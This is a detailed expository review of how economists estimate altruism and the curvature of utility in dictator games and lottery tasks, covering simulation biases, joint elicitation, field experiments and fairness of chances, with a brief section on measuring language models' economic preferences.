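Some researchers make the opposite simplification. To find out whether people's utility has the same shape for others' money as for their own, they assume that people value a dollar for someone else as much as a dollar for themselves, which sets α to 0.5. Gauriot and colleagues list nine studies that compare either risk aversion or the response to incentives for self and for others, and eight of them make this assumption. The exception is Exley, who used her price list to allow for unequal weights before she compared attitudes to risk.

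Gauriot and colleagues simulated dictators with an α of one third and a coefficient of 0.6 for both payoffs. They then fitted a model that assumed an α of 0.5 and let the coefficients differ. The estimates averaged 0.46 for r_s and 0.69 for r_o, and the test wrongly rejected equal coefficients in every trial.

These dictators give less than they would if their α were 0.5. A model with α fixed at 0.5 can match the smaller gifts only if the recipient's money loses value faster than the dictator's. A researcher might conclude that people are more averse to risk with others' money than with their own, or that higher pay motivates them less when they work for charity.

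Experiments that assume equal weights can make this error when a choice sets the other person's gain against something the chooser values, such as money or effort. If every option in a lottery task pays only the other person, the error doesn't arise, because α multiplies the utility of every option by the same number and doesn't change which is best.

### How much weight the simulations can bear

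Gauriot and colleagues recovered the true values when they let the two coefficients differ, so the bias must come from restricting them to be equal, not from the sample size or the estimation method. A researcher with data this rich can also fit both models and test whether the restriction significantly worsens the fit.

The size of the bias in existing studies is unknown. Gauriot and colleagues did not re-estimate any real experiment. Their hypothetical dictators follow the two-term utility function exactly, apart from random errors of a known form, and everyone in a group is identical. The coefficients come from the range found in the literature, but few studies measure both in the same people, so nobody knows how common a gap as large as 0.4 is.

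The percentages also depend on the unit of money. When the coefficients differ, changing the unit changes the true α but not the estimate from a model that assumes equal curvature. With coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, the estimate of 0.74 would be more than five times the true value if the unit were a hundred times smaller, and 15% below it if the unit were a hundred times larger.

This complicates the comparisons of gender and motive. The simulated men and women have equal values of α only in the original unit. In units a hundred times larger, the women's α would be 0.80 and the men's 0.09, a wider gap than the estimates of 0.69 and 0.22. The estimates still reflect a real difference in behaviour, since at equal payoffs of around 14 the women would give up much more of their own money for the recipient than the men would. As with Cleo and Dan, however, the order depends on the size of the payoffs,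 and the men would give up more at equal payoffs below 1 unit.

Comparing people with and without the 20 dollars avoids this difficulty. Both true coefficients are 0.6, so α is 0.5 in any unit of money. The difference between 0.62 and 0.50 is therefore clearly an error.

### A precedent from discount rates

Economists met a similar problem when they measured patience. A person's discount rate is how much less they value a benefit for each year they have to wait. Experimenters estimate it by offering a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. If someone needs 18% more money to wait a year, their discount rate is 18% only if their utility rises in proportion to money. If utility is curved, so that each extra dollar adds less than the last, 18% more money brings less than 18% more utility, and the person is more patient than an 18% discount rate implies.

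Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, asked adults across Denmark to choose between lotteries and between payments at different dates. They estimated the curvature of utility and the discount rate together in a single model, using the lottery choices to identify the curvature and the payment choices to identify the rate. The estimated discount rate was 25.2% a year when they assumed utility was linear and 10.1% when they allowed for curvature. Gauriot and colleagues modelled their argument about altruism on this study.

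The correction was also large in a second Danish sample. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Discounting Behavior*, describe a 2009 experiment with 413 adults. Each participant made 40 choices between sums payable at different dates, two weeks to a year apart, and 40 choices between lotteries. Participants had a 10% chance of being paid for one of their choices in each set. The estimated curvature coefficient was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.73). Assuming linear utility gave a discount rate of 18.3%, while the joint estimate was 8.9%. The confidence intervals for the two rates, 15.5% to 21.2% and 7.4% to 10.4%, do not overlap.

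Suppose someone is indifferent between 3,000 kroner today and 3,549 kroner in a year, which is 18.3% more. Andersen and colleagues assume that people add such sums to about 130 kroner of ordinary daily spending. With a coefficient of 0.65, the later sum then adds only 8.7% more utility than the earlier one, so the person's discount rate is 8.7% rather than 18.3%.

Estimating altruism is harder in one respect, because there are two coefficients to measure and ignoring them can bias the estimate in either direction. Andersen and colleagues use the same utility function for money at both dates, so they have only one coefficient to measure, and ignoring it makes people who dislike risk look too impatient. The Danish estimates also depend on the assumption, criticised by other researchers, that the curvature shown in choices between lotteries is the curvature that matters for waiting.

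### Misdelivered letters to rich and poor households

A field experiment provides a real counterpart to the simulated windfall of 20 dollars. For *Are the rich more selfish than the poor*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2017) deliberately misdelivered envelopes to 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. The rich households had an average wealth of about 2.5 million euros, and the poor households about 27,000. Each envelope was partly transparent and showed a card from a grandfather to his grandson, Joost, along with 5 or 20 euros. Half of the envelopes held the money as a banknote, which the household could keep, and the other half as a bank transfer card, which only Joost could use.

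Rich households returned 81% of the envelopes and poor households 38%. This gap may overstate how much more considerate the rich were, because a banknote may be worth more to a household with little money. Whether the envelope held a banknote or a transfer card seemed to matter more to the poor, who returned 28% of the banknotes and 48% of the cards, while the rich returned 77% and 86%.

Andreoni and colleagues also found that poor households returned fewer transfer cards as the weeks after payday passed, with no such decline among the rich. They suggest that financial pressure made it harder to attend to a small favour for a stranger.

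They built these effects into a simple model. A household returns a transfer card if its willingness to help outweighs its financial pressure, which grows by the same amount each week after payday. To return cash, its willingness to help must also outweigh the net benefit of keeping the money, which is the money's value after allowing for any guilt. Random variation between households accounts for the rest. Andreoni and colleagues call the willingness to help "altruism", but it covers any reason for returning an envelope and, unlike α here, is not a share of weight between 0 and 1.

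The estimated willingness to help was 0.78 for the rich and 0.85 for the poor, a difference well within the margin of error. The net benefit of keeping cash was 1.46 for the poor and close to zero for the rich. Andreoni and colleagues concluded that the two groups had the same social preferences and that the rich simply had more money.

The estimates don't support a conclusion that strong. The standard error of the difference in willingness is 0.38, about five times the difference itself. If a poor household under no pressure had an 80% chance of returning a transfer card, the 95% confidence interval for a rich household's chance would run from about 51% to 94%.

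The result also depends on what the model assumes about payday. In the week of payday, the model's estimates imply that poor households return 66% of transfer cards and rich households 82%, a statistically significant gap. The gap disappears only because the model assumes that households still feel one week's worth of pressure in that week, and removes the effect of that pressure too. Andreoni and colleagues consider this assumption cautious because the poor may be under even more pressure, though the experiment could not measure how much.

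The experiment also does not measure curvature directly. If the value of the money were the main reason for keeping it, households should have kept more of the 20-euro notes than of the 5-euro notes. Poor households returned 22% of the 20-euro notes and 33% of the 5-euro notes, while rich households returned 71% and 82%. But there were only 45 households for each combination of wealth and note value, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

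The version published four years later, *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021), does not repeat the claim that rich and poor have the same preferences. In a regression that controlled for the type of contents, the weeks since payday and the distance to a mailbox, the richer households were still 31 percentage points more likely to return a transfer card. Differences in wealth, education or social status might explain the gap, but Andreoni and colleagues write that their data cannot identify the mechanism.

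## Measuring curvature with lotteries to correct the weight

A researcher can try to measure the curvature of a person's utility with lotteries instead of guessing it. Under expected utility theory, the same curve determines how fast additional money loses value to a person and which gambles they accept. Gauriot and colleagues propose an experiment with three tasks: lotteries over the participant's own money, lotteries over another person's money, and a dictator game in which the price of giving varies. The researcher estimates r_s, r_o and α together from these tasks, much as Andersen and colleagues estimated discount rates together with curvature.

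### Three tasks and one model

In the lotteries over the participant's own money, the other person's payoff is the same whatever the participant chooses. The factor 1 − α multiplies the utility of every option, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the answers depend only on r_s.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum that a person considers exactly as good. For an even chance of 25 dollars or 1 dollar, which pays 13 dollars on average, the certainty equivalent c satisfies

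c^(1 − r_s) = 0.5 × 25^(1 − r_s) + 0.5 × 1^(1 − r_s)

The lotteries over the recipient's money work in the same way, except that α multiplies every option and drops out, leaving only r_o. The participant still makes the choices, because r_o describes how the participant values what the recipient gets. If recipients chose instead, the lotteries would measure their own attitudes to risk.

Ann, Bob, Cleo and Dan all keep 8 dollars and give 2 when the price of giving is 1, but most of their certainty equivalents for this gamble differ:

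| | r_s | r_o | Gamble over own money | Gamble over the other's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0.5 | $9.00 | $9.00 |
| Bob | 1 | 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Cleo | 0.7 | 0.3 | $7.27 | $10.71 |
| Dan | 0.3 | 0.7 | $10.71 | $7.27 |

Once the researcher knows both coefficients, a single division of money is enough to find the weight, but small errors in curvature still matter. If the researcher estimates Cleo's r_s as 0.6 instead of 0.7, her relative weight will be 23% too high. If Cleo had kept 80 dollars instead of 8, the same mistake would make it 55% too high. Yet her certainty equivalent would be $8.13 at 0.6 and $7.27 at 0.7, a difference that a price list with 1-dollar steps could easily miss.

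This is one reason to fit all the choices together instead of calculating one parameter after another. As in the simulations, the researcher looks for the values of α, r_s, r_o and the amount of random error that make the observed choices most probable. The margin of error for α then includes the uncertainty about curvature, whereas a calculation that treats r_s and r_o as exact makes α look more certain than it is. The divisions of money also help measure curvature, since they depend on it too.

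In the model, α multiplies the utility differences between lotteries for the other person, so someone with a low α makes more random errors when choosing for others than for themselves. If the researcher assumes the same amount of error in every task, people who merely pay less attention when choosing for a stranger will look less altruistic. Using a separate error parameter for choices made for others avoids this problem.

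Gauriot and colleagues warn that the method requires participants to make many decisions, which may be impossible when time or money is limited. In an experiment on how risk affects giving, Freundt and Lange (2017) had already measured givers' risk preferences over both their own payoffs and the recipient's.

In *Eliciting Preferences for Risk and Altruism* (2022), Gauriot, Heger and Slonim reported a laboratory experiment that measured risk preferences and altruism together. They found that the standard simplifying assumptions about risk preferences significantly biased the estimates of altruism. They think this bias is a particular problem for comparisons by gender and wealth, and may have led researchers to the wrong conclusions about which sex is more generous and how selfish the rich are.

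The experiment extends the argument from simulated dictators to real people, whose true α is unknown. The joint estimate is better only if the curvature people show in lotteries also applies to their giving.

### Taking risks with a stranger's money

Experiments disagree about how much r_s and r_o differ, and even about which is larger. The estimates of 0.69 for people's own money and 0.25 for other people's come from *Are You Risk Averse over Other People's Money?* (Chakravarty, Harrison and colleagues, 2011). If these estimates are typical, studies that assume equal curvature overestimate altruism.

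An earlier working paper with the same title, by Chakravarty, Harrison and colleagues (2005), describes the lottery experiment. Thirty-seven students at a leading business school in India each completed two price lists, one for their own money and one for the money of an anonymous student in another room. The safe lottery paid 400 or 500 rupees and the risky one paid 25 or 960. These prizes are in almost exactly the same proportions as Holt and Laury's and were worth about 5.5 times as much at the official exchange rate.

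On average, the students chose the safe lottery 6.35 times out of ten for themselves and 5.03 times for the stranger. In the 2005 analysis, the gap between the two coefficients was 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.48), compared with 0.44 in the published estimates.

The students did not think that strangers liked risk more than they did. When Chakravarty and colleagues asked them to guess how many safe choices the others in the room had made for themselves, the average guess was 5.95. The students therefore took more risk for a stranger than they expected people like that stranger to take for themselves.

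Chakravarty and colleagues point out that people also take more risk in hypothetical choices. The explanation may be similar, because in both cases the chooser has no money of their own at stake.

Other experiments found the opposite. Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga (2017), in *Risk-taking on Behalf of Others*, used three methods and found a weak tendency to take less risk with another person's money. Their participants were also quite inconsistent when they chose for others.

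### What a selfish person's choices for others reveal

A wholly selfish person has no reason to prefer either of two lotteries whose prizes go to a stranger. Their α is 0, so both options have a utility of 0 in every row of the price list. They may switch at the top, in the middle or at random, and any of these answers is consistent with any value of r_o. The answers look like ordinary data, so a researcher who averages them with everyone else's will treat them as evidence about attitudes to risk.

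In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) tried to solve this by having participants express the value of the other person's outcomes in their own money. They recruited 300 US adults and excluded 33 who made two or more clearly inferior choices, which left 267.

Suppose a participant considers $9 for themselves as good as a 50% chance of $18.50. Agranov and colleagues double both amounts and give them to the other person. They then use two price lists to measure how much of their own money the participant considers as good as a sure $18 for the other person, and how much as good as a 50% chance of $37 for the other person. If the participant's power curve for their own money has the same exponent as their curve for the other person's money, the two measured amounts are equal. If the sure $18 is worth more to them, they are more risk-averse for the other person than for themselves.

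The costless version of the task doesn't use the participant's own money. It finds the sure amount for the other person that the participant considers as good as a 50% chance of $18.50 for that person. If that amount is above $9, the participant is more risk-averse for themselves than for the other person.

Agranov and colleagues classified 54 of the 267 participants, or 20%, as selfish in the questions about risk. In at least two of six questions, these people preferred any chance of money for themselves to money for the other person. The table excludes them from the costly results but includes them in the costless ones.

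| Participants' attitude to risk | Costly, 50% chance | Costless, 50% chance | Costly, 80% chance | Costless, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More risk-averse for themselves | 24% | 60% | 28% | 56% |
| Equally risk-averse | 31% | 13% | 33% | 8% |
| Less risk-averse for themselves | 45% | 27% | 39% | 36% |

The costless results agree with the Indian experiment, which also used costless choices, but the costly results show the opposite. If someone is less risk-averse for themselves than for others, their r_s is below their r_o, and assuming equal curvature would tend to underestimate their altruism. How curvature is measured can therefore change the direction of the correction as well as its size.

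Selfish people do not explain the disagreement, since removing them hardly changed the results. Among the rest, the costless method classified 63% as more risk-averse for themselves than for others and 25% as less. Half of the selfish people also appeared more risk-averse for themselves in the costless task with a 50% chance, although their answers need not reflect any preference.

They also cannot explain most of the gap in India. If a fifth of the students there had chosen at random for the stranger, that fifth would have averaged five safe choices. If the rest had chosen for the stranger as they did for themselves, the overall average would have been 6.08, well above the actual 5.03.

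In an April 2026 revision, Agranov and colleagues suggest that even people who care about others tolerate more risk on others' behalf when the choice costs them nothing, and think harder when they have to give something up. Costly choices have their own complication, because people may use risk as an excuse to keep the money, as Exley found with gifts to charity.

The design of the lists may also have contributed. In the costless list, the sure sum rose from 0 to 26 dollars, so its midpoint was 13. In the list for participants' own gambles, it fell from 18 dollars to 0, so its midpoint was 9. Participants who tended to switch near the middle of a list would therefore look more risk-averse when choosing for themselves. The two costly lists had the same range, so this habit would make those answers more alike, which fits the larger share of people classified as equally risk-averse.

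### When the model leaves out the weight

Agranov and colleagues also fitted power curves to the answers. In their model, x dollars are worth x^θ_M when the chooser gets the money and x^θ_O when the other person does, apart from a discount for delayed payments. Each exponent is 1 minus the corresponding curvature coefficient, so a lower exponent means more aversion to risk. For the costly choices of the non-selfish participants, the estimated exponents were 0.62 for the self and 0.55 for the other, each with a standard error of 0.02. Agranov and colleagues concluded that people are more risk-averse for others.

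The fitted curves contain no altruism weight, although an example in the theoretical part of the paper includes a constant that could serve as one. In the fitted model, a payment of one dollar to the other person is always worth exactly as much to the chooser as a payment of one dollar to themselves. The model can fit someone who values 18 dollars for the other person at less than 18 of their own only if θ_O is lower than θ_M.

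Take a person whose exponent is 0.62 for both payoffs and whose relative weight is 0.8, which corresponds to an α of 0.44. They consider 18 dollars for the other as good as 12.56 of their own, because 12.56^0.62 equals 0.8 × 18^0.62. Without a weight, the model can match this answer only if 18^θ_O equals 12.56^0.62, so

θ_O = 0.62 + ln 0.8/ln 18 = 0.54

The person now appears more risk-averse for the other, although the question involved no risk. The amounts in the experiment depended on participants' earlier answers, but any prize for the other between 14 and 39 dollars gives an exponent between 0.54 and 0.56. A relative weight of 0.8 could therefore produce an estimate close to the published 0.55 even if people had the same attitude to risk for themselves and for others.

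This is arithmetic on the published formula. Finding how much of the difference between 0.62 and 0.55 comes from the missing weight would require fitting a model that includes a weight to the participants' answers.

Some published results suggest that the missing weight matters. When Agranov and colleagues estimated the curves separately for 191 people, 81% appeared more risk-averse for the other person than for themselves. Comparing the answers directly gave a share of only 45% for the 50% gambles and 39% for the 80% gambles. A model without a weight would produce this kind of gap, because it lowers θ_O for anyone who values the other's money less than their own.

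Another reason for caution is that the estimated exponent depends on the unit of money. The 18-dollar answer implies an exponent of 0.54 if the amounts are in dollars, but 0.59 if they are in cents. A person's attitude to risk can't depend on which unit the researcher uses.

Agranov and colleagues also tested which method better predicts a question they had held back, in which participants chose between a sure sum for themselves and a lottery for the other. The estimates from costly choices did better, but this doesn't show that costly choices measure attitudes to risk more accurately. The question depends on how much people value the other's money relative to their own. An exponent fitted to costly choices partly reflects this, while one fitted to costless choices does not. Without a weight on the other's money, the costless estimates of 0.63 for the self and 0.67 for the other imply that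 18 dollars for the other are worth 21.63 of the chooser's own.

The percentages in the table do not have this problem. The weight multiplies the values of the other's sure sum and the other's lottery by the same factor, so it does not affect which is worth more. For the costly questions, the finding still holds that people who were less risk-averse for themselves than for the other outnumbered those who were more risk-averse for themselves.

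The same experiment could also provide an estimate of the weight. Someone who considers 5 dollars as good as a 50% chance of 20 dollars has square-root utility for their own money. Suppose they value both 10 dollars for the other person and a 50% chance of 40 dollars for the other person at 6.40 dollars of their own. Because the two values are equal, r_o is also 0.5, and their relative weight is √6.4 divided by √10, or 0.8.

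Even the exponent for people's own money is uncertain. The median participant valued a 50% chance of 18.50 dollars at 9 dollars, which implies an exponent of 0.96. The median value for an 80% chance of 19.50 dollars was 10 dollars, which implies 0.33. Under expected utility with a power curve, the same exponent should fit both answers, and the estimate of 0.62 is a compromise between them. People may not weigh probabilities as expected utility assumes. They may also have been drawn to the middle of the list, since one median is the middle row and the other is next to it.

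These differences can have a large effect on α. For a dictator who keeps 8 dollars and gives 2 at a price of 1, the published Indian coefficients imply an α of 0.22. The American estimates imply 0.38 with the costly method and 0.37 with the costless one. Most of the difference between the two countries' figures comes from r_s, because the recipient gets too little for r_o to matter much. If the dictator keeps 80 dollars and gives 20, the two American methods differ more, implying 0.42 and 0.35 respectively.

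### Estimates for language models

Researchers have begun to estimate similar parameters for language models. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments that differed in the expected value and variability of their returns. All twelve were risk-averse, but to different degrees. The models ranked investments consistently, but moving an option within the menu or adding a clearly worse third option could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another.

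Buchanan and Foster's utility function has one parameter for risk aversion and no payoff for anyone else, so it can't measure α or r_o. They also trained one model to have risk attitudes they had chosen in advance, and its choices matched those targets closely. If the same technique worked for payoffs to others, researchers could test joint elicitation on an agent whose α and curvature they had chosen.

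*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates language models' altruism, defined as the share of the weight on material payoffs that goes to the partner's payoff. It infers altruism from three games in which individual and shared interests conflict, such as managing a common resource. It fits altruism together with the models' concern for inequality and the environment, and with features of how they make decisions, including how far ahead they plan, how erratically they choose and whether they tend to repeat their last action.

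A language model that plans only one round ahead may take too much from a common resource even if it puts a high weight on its partner's payoff. An observer who assumed perfect planning would mistake this for selfishness. The joint fit is designed to separate preferences from poor planning and error, and it predicted new choices better than fits that assumed optimal planning. It is not designed to separate preferences from curvature.

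Abels and colleagues also estimated language models' preferences from 15 standard tests, based on work that included Andreoni and Miller's dictator games. These estimates did not consistently predict what the same models did in the three games, although preferences fitted to one game helped somewhat to predict behavior in the others. Joint elicitation with people faces a similar risk, because it uses the curvature measured from their choices between lotteries to interpret how they give money away.

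## Whether attitudes to risk reveal the curvature that governs giving

The lottery correction works only if the same utility function governs a person's choices between gambles and their gifts. Riskless choices about how to divide money can't establish this, because they reveal only how the person ranks the possible divisions. If a function W(s, o) reproduces that ranking, so does any increasing function φ(W), such as its square root or cube, since the division with the highest W also has the highest φ(W).

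Choices between gambles also depend on φ. Suppose an agent can have a sure outcome with W = 1 or a coin flip between outcomes with W = 4 and W = 0. An agent that maximises the expected value of W takes the coin flip, because its expected W is 2. An agent that maximises the expected value of √W is indifferent, because that value is 1 for both options. The two agents would still make the same gifts.

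Joint elicitation, which estimates α, r_s and r_o from lotteries and gifts together, assumes that φ is a straight line. Eva, a hypothetical dictator, violates this assumption because she maximises the expected value of √W when chance is involved. She has a coefficient of 0.3 for both payoffs and an α of 0.40, so she keeps 8 dollars and gives 2, as Ann, Bob, Cleo and Dan do.

In lotteries over Eva's own money, with nothing for the recipient, W is proportional to s^0.7 and √W to s^0.35, so her choices imply a coefficient of 0.65. Lotteries over the recipient's money, with nothing for Eva, give the same coefficient, so the observer has no reason to doubt it. Using 0.65, the observer infers from the split of 8 and 2 a relative weight of 4^(−0.65), or 0.41, and an α of 0.29 instead of 0.40.

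The observer will also predict Eva's gifts badly. If the price of giving falls to 0.5, the estimates imply that she will keep 7.34 of her 10 dollars and the recipient will get 5.33. She will actually keep 4.42, and the recipient will get 11.15.

Enough riskless data would expose the problem. If W is the sum of one term for each person's payoff, divisions at varied prices and budgets determine α and both coefficients. This requirement rules out √W as a description of Eva's gifts, because the square root of such a sum is not a sum of that kind. The observer would find a coefficient of 0.3 from her gifts and 0.65 from her gambles. Eva's gambles help to predict her choices under risk, but they make the estimate of α worse.

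### A coin flip that tests for a separate attitude to risk

A pair of coin flips can test whether φ is a straight line. In the first flip, both people get a high payoff or both get a low one. In the second, one person gets the high payoff and the other the low one, and the coin decides who gets which. Each person has an even chance of the high or low payoff in both flips. So if W is a sum of two terms and φ is a straight line, the flips have the same expected utility, and the agent is indifferent between them whatever its α, r_s and r_o.

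If the payoffs are 30 dollars and 0, Eva prefers the second flip, in which someone always gets the 30 dollars and W never falls to zero. She would find the first flip equally attractive if its high payoff were about 80 dollars for each person.

Eva's φ also affects how she values lotteries over her own money. Her certainty equivalent for an even chance of $25 or $1 is $7.70 if the recipient gets nothing either way, but $9.55 if the recipient gets $25 either way. If φ were straight, the recipient's fixed payoff would not change her certainty equivalent. Experimenters can therefore look for a curved φ by varying the recipient's fixed payoff while the participant chooses between gambles.

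A dislike of unequal outcomes confounds the coin-flip test. An agent with a straight φ who dislikes inequality will prefer the first flip, because it leaves both people with the same amount. If Eva also disliked inequality, that dislike would favor the first flip while the curvature of her φ favored the second. Suppose each unequal outcome lowered her W by 40% of what 30 dollars for herself adds to it. She would then be indifferent between the flips and would pass the test, even though her φ is still a square root.

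Feldman and López Vargas (2023) ran essentially this test with many different stakes in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*. Participants divided a budget between two securities, each of which paid out in one of two equally likely states. In one task, the other person always received the same payment as the participant. In another, the other person received what the participant would have received in the opposite state. An agent with an additive W and a straight φ would divide the budget the same way in both tasks.

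Participants were over 50% more likely to choose the safe option when taking a risk would leave the two people unequal. A φ like Eva's predicts the opposite, because when one person gains and the other loses, the gain partly offsets the loss. On average, dislike of unequal outcomes evidently had the stronger influence. The result doesn't show that φ is straight, because this dislike could have masked a weaker effect of a curved φ.

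A researcher also needs riskless choices to separate the two. Someone who dislikes inequality will also show it when dividing money without risk, so the researcher can include that dislike in W before estimating the shape of φ. Feldman and López Vargas included such a task, with 50 budgets, and estimated attitudes to risk, altruism and inequality separately for each participant.

r_s is the coefficient most likely to be misestimated. When a participant's own lottery can leave the two people with unequal payoffs, the participant may choose cautiously partly because they dislike inequality. If so, a researcher who attributes all of that caution to curvature will overestimate r_s.

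### When personal and social choices are linked

Choices under risk can still be predictable when φ is curved. In *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance*, Kariv and Zame (2008) proved that an observer can work out how a person ranks lotteries that affect everyone from how they rank lotteries over their own money when others get nothing and how they rank riskless allocations among everyone.

The main condition is weak independence. Suppose two lotteries have the same probabilities, and a person considers each outcome of the first at least as good as the matching outcome of the second. Weak independence requires that they consider the first lottery at least as good as the second. A person can satisfy this condition without maximizing expected utility.

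The person must also consider no outcome worse than everyone getting nothing. And for every allocation, there must be some sum that the person would like at least as much if it were paid to them alone. The two-term utility function satisfies both conditions if α and both coefficients are below 1.

The proof replaces each outcome with its selfish equivalent, the amount that the person would find equally good if they received it and the recipient got nothing. For Eva, 8 dollars for herself and 2 for the recipient are as good as 11.00 for herself and nothing for the recipient. Her selfish equivalent is 61.87 dollars if both get 30, and 16.56 if only the recipient gets 30.

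Eva therefore values the first coin flip the same as an even chance of $61.87 or nothing, and the second the same as an even chance of $30 or $16.56. Her choices among lotteries over her own money imply a coefficient of 0.65, which gives the two flips certainty equivalents of $8.54 and $22.63. An observer can predict that she prefers the second flip without seeing her choose between risks that affect two people.

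The conditions on spite and altruism ensure that every outcome has a selfish equivalent. Kariv and Zame give the example of a spiteful person who cares only about how far ahead of the other they are. When the other person has nothing, this person can never be behind, so we can't infer from their choices between lotteries over their own money what risks they would take to avoid falling behind. A similar problem arises with an extremely altruistic person if there is no sum for themselves that they would value as much as a large gain for the other person.

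*Linking Social and Personal Preferences* (Zame, Tungodden and colleagues, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a link between personal preferences, social preferences and attitudes to risk. It also tests the theory with choices in three domains: risky choices for oneself, riskless choices that affect oneself and another person, and risky choices that affect both. Choices within each domain were generally consistent, although many people made some errors. After allowing for these errors, Zame and colleagues found that a large majority of participants chose in agreement with the theory across domains.

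Earlier results were less favourable. In a 2009 talk, *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Kariv and Zame described experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles and Yale Law School. Their theory implies that someone who never gives anything away in riskless choices should treat a risk shared with another person exactly like a purely personal risk. Many selfish participants did so, but a substantial number did not. The revealed preference test then available was too weak to separate participants who fitted the theory from those who didn't. The 2026 study uses a new test.

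The 2026 finding supports a link between the domains, but the lottery correction requires more than a link. Eva satisfies all the conditions in the 2008 theorem, yet using her lottery choices to correct her α still gives the wrong answer. The theorem allows an observer to combine W, learned from riskless choices, with φ, learned from gambles, but not to learn the curvature of W from gambles. Selfish participants can also behave consistently with the theory without revealing anything about the curvature that governs giving, because they don't give.

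### Do cautious people give differently?

If the same curve governs both gambling and giving, people who are more averse to risk should give differently from others, in ways the model can predict. In an early experiment, Brennan, González and colleagues (2008) found no relation between attitudes to risk and concern for others (*Attitudes toward private and collective risk in individual and strategic choice situations*), but Cettolin, Riedl and Tran (2016) later found one (*Giving in the Face of Risk*).

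Cettolin and colleagues ran two experiments in which two people earned money together by positioning sliders on a screen, and one of them divided it. In one experiment, the recipient's share was risky. For example, the recipient might have an even chance of getting double the share or nothing. In the other, the giver's share was risky in the same way. The researchers also measured each giver's coefficient of risk aversion with six lotteries over the giver's own money.

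More risk-averse givers gave more when the recipient's share was risky and less when their own share was risky. Cettolin and colleagues interpret this as compensation for whoever bears the risk. Givers' beliefs about other people's attitudes to risk had almost no predictive power, which supports treating r_o as part of the giver's own preferences.

The two-term model explains only some of these results. Ann, whose coefficients are both 0.5, gives 2 of her 10 dollars when nothing is risky. If the money she gives has an even chance of being doubled or lost, the model predicts that she gives $1.11, because she considers a risky dollar less valuable to the recipient. If the risk instead applies to the money she keeps, the model predicts that she gives $3.33. In the experiments, greater risk to the recipient tended to reduce giving, but greater risk to the giver had no effect.

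The model also predicts that among givers with the same α below one half, those with a higher shared coefficient give more in both experiments. Instead, more risk-averse givers gave less when their own share was risky. Differences in α between more and less risk-averse people could explain this. Even so, the results give reason not to assume that a coefficient estimated from personal lotteries applies unchanged to gifts.

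*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) compares attitudes to personal risk with attitudes to inequality across a society, using a survey of 300 people in the UK. Participants first chose, in a medical setting, between a guaranteed life situation and a gamble that could leave them better off, worse off or, in some questions, dead. They then chose between societies with different levels and distributions of life satisfaction, without knowing their own place in them.

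A majority of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk for themselves, and this pattern was unrelated to their political views. People who thought only of their own prospects would be equally averse to both, because they would treat an unequal society as a gamble over the position they might end up in.

An observer who measured these people's curvature with personal gambles would underestimate how quickly they think extra life satisfaction loses value across a society. This is the reverse of Eva's case, where gambles show too much curvature. If someone keeps 8 dollars and gives 2, an observer who used too low a coefficient would overestimate α.

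The study can't show whether people apply a more sharply curved utility function to others or dislike inequality. The choices were hypothetical, and the medical setting may have affected how people responded to personal risk. Life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 is a different quantity from money, so the size of the gap doesn't apply to a dictator game.

### Fair chances and fair outcomes

Risk also creates a form of fairness that riskless choices can't reveal. Feldman and López Vargas describe someone with one concert ticket that both they and a friend want. The person may prefer to toss a coin for it, which gives both of them the same chance even though only one will get the ticket.

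Expected utility can't explain a strict preference for tossing the coin, because the expected utility of the toss is the average of its two outcomes' utilities and so can't exceed the higher one. This holds even if φ is curved, since the average of two values of φ(W) can't exceed the larger value. Someone who prefers the toss also violates weak independence, since replacing the worse outcome with the better one would make the lottery less attractive to them.

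A model that Fudenberg and Levine introduced, and that Saito derived from axioms in 2013, combines concern for outcomes with concern for chances. It starts from a riskless utility function that penalises inequality:

u(s, o) = s − b·max(0, o − s) − g·max(0, s − o)

The constant b is the cost of each dollar by which the person is behind, and g is the cost of each dollar by which they are ahead. The value of a lottery is then

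m·E[u(s, o)] + (1 − m)·u(E[s], E[o])

where E denotes a probability-weighted average and m is the weight on final outcomes. The second term compares the two people's average payoffs, and so captures fairness of chances.

Suppose a prize is worth 40 dollars, b and g are both 0.7, and m is 0.25. Keeping the prize is worth 40 − 28 = 12. If the person tosses a coin for it, the outcomes average −8, but each person's expected payoff is 20. The toss is therefore worth 0.25 × (−8) + 0.75 × 20 = 13, so the person tosses the coin.

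In *Dictating the Risk*, Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012) tested for both kinds of fairness with 152 undergraduates. The dictators divided 100 tokens in six tasks. In one task, the recipient received the tokens as money. In another, the tokens bought the recipient a greater chance of a fixed prize. In a third, the dictator and recipient competed for a single prize, and each token the dictator gave moved some of the dictator's chance of winning to the recipient.

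Dictators generally gave up less when their tokens bought only a chance of a payoff, but those who gave more in the standard game were also more likely to equalise the chances of winning. These results don't fit a dictator who cared only about expected payoffs, who would have given the same amount in every task because a given number of tokens always had the same expected payoffs. They also don't fit a dictator who cared only about final outcomes and preferred to be ahead, who would have given nothing when only one person could win.

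The fall in giving is consistent with expected utility. Ann would give 2 dollars if the recipient received them for certain, but she gives nothing if each dollar she gives up buys the recipient a 10% chance of 10 dollars. The difference between the two gifts could therefore help an observer estimate r_o. But if a giver also wants the recipient to have a fair chance, that wish affects the difference too, and the estimate of r_o will be wrong.

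Sharing the chances of a single prize can distort the estimate of α even more. Under expected utility, each percentage point of probability given away lowers the dictator's expected utility by the same amount and raises the recipient's by the same amount. A dictator should therefore keep all the chances or give them all away, unless they are exactly indifferent about who wins. A dictator who strictly prefers to keep the prize but gives away 20% of the chances for the sake of fairness will therefore appear indifferent, which implies an α of exactly one half when the coefficients are equal.

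Such choices are common. Feldman and López Vargas gave each participant 28 decisions about how to divide the chances of two outcomes, one better for each person. Depending on the classification method, 50% to 60% of participants consistently sought fairer chances.

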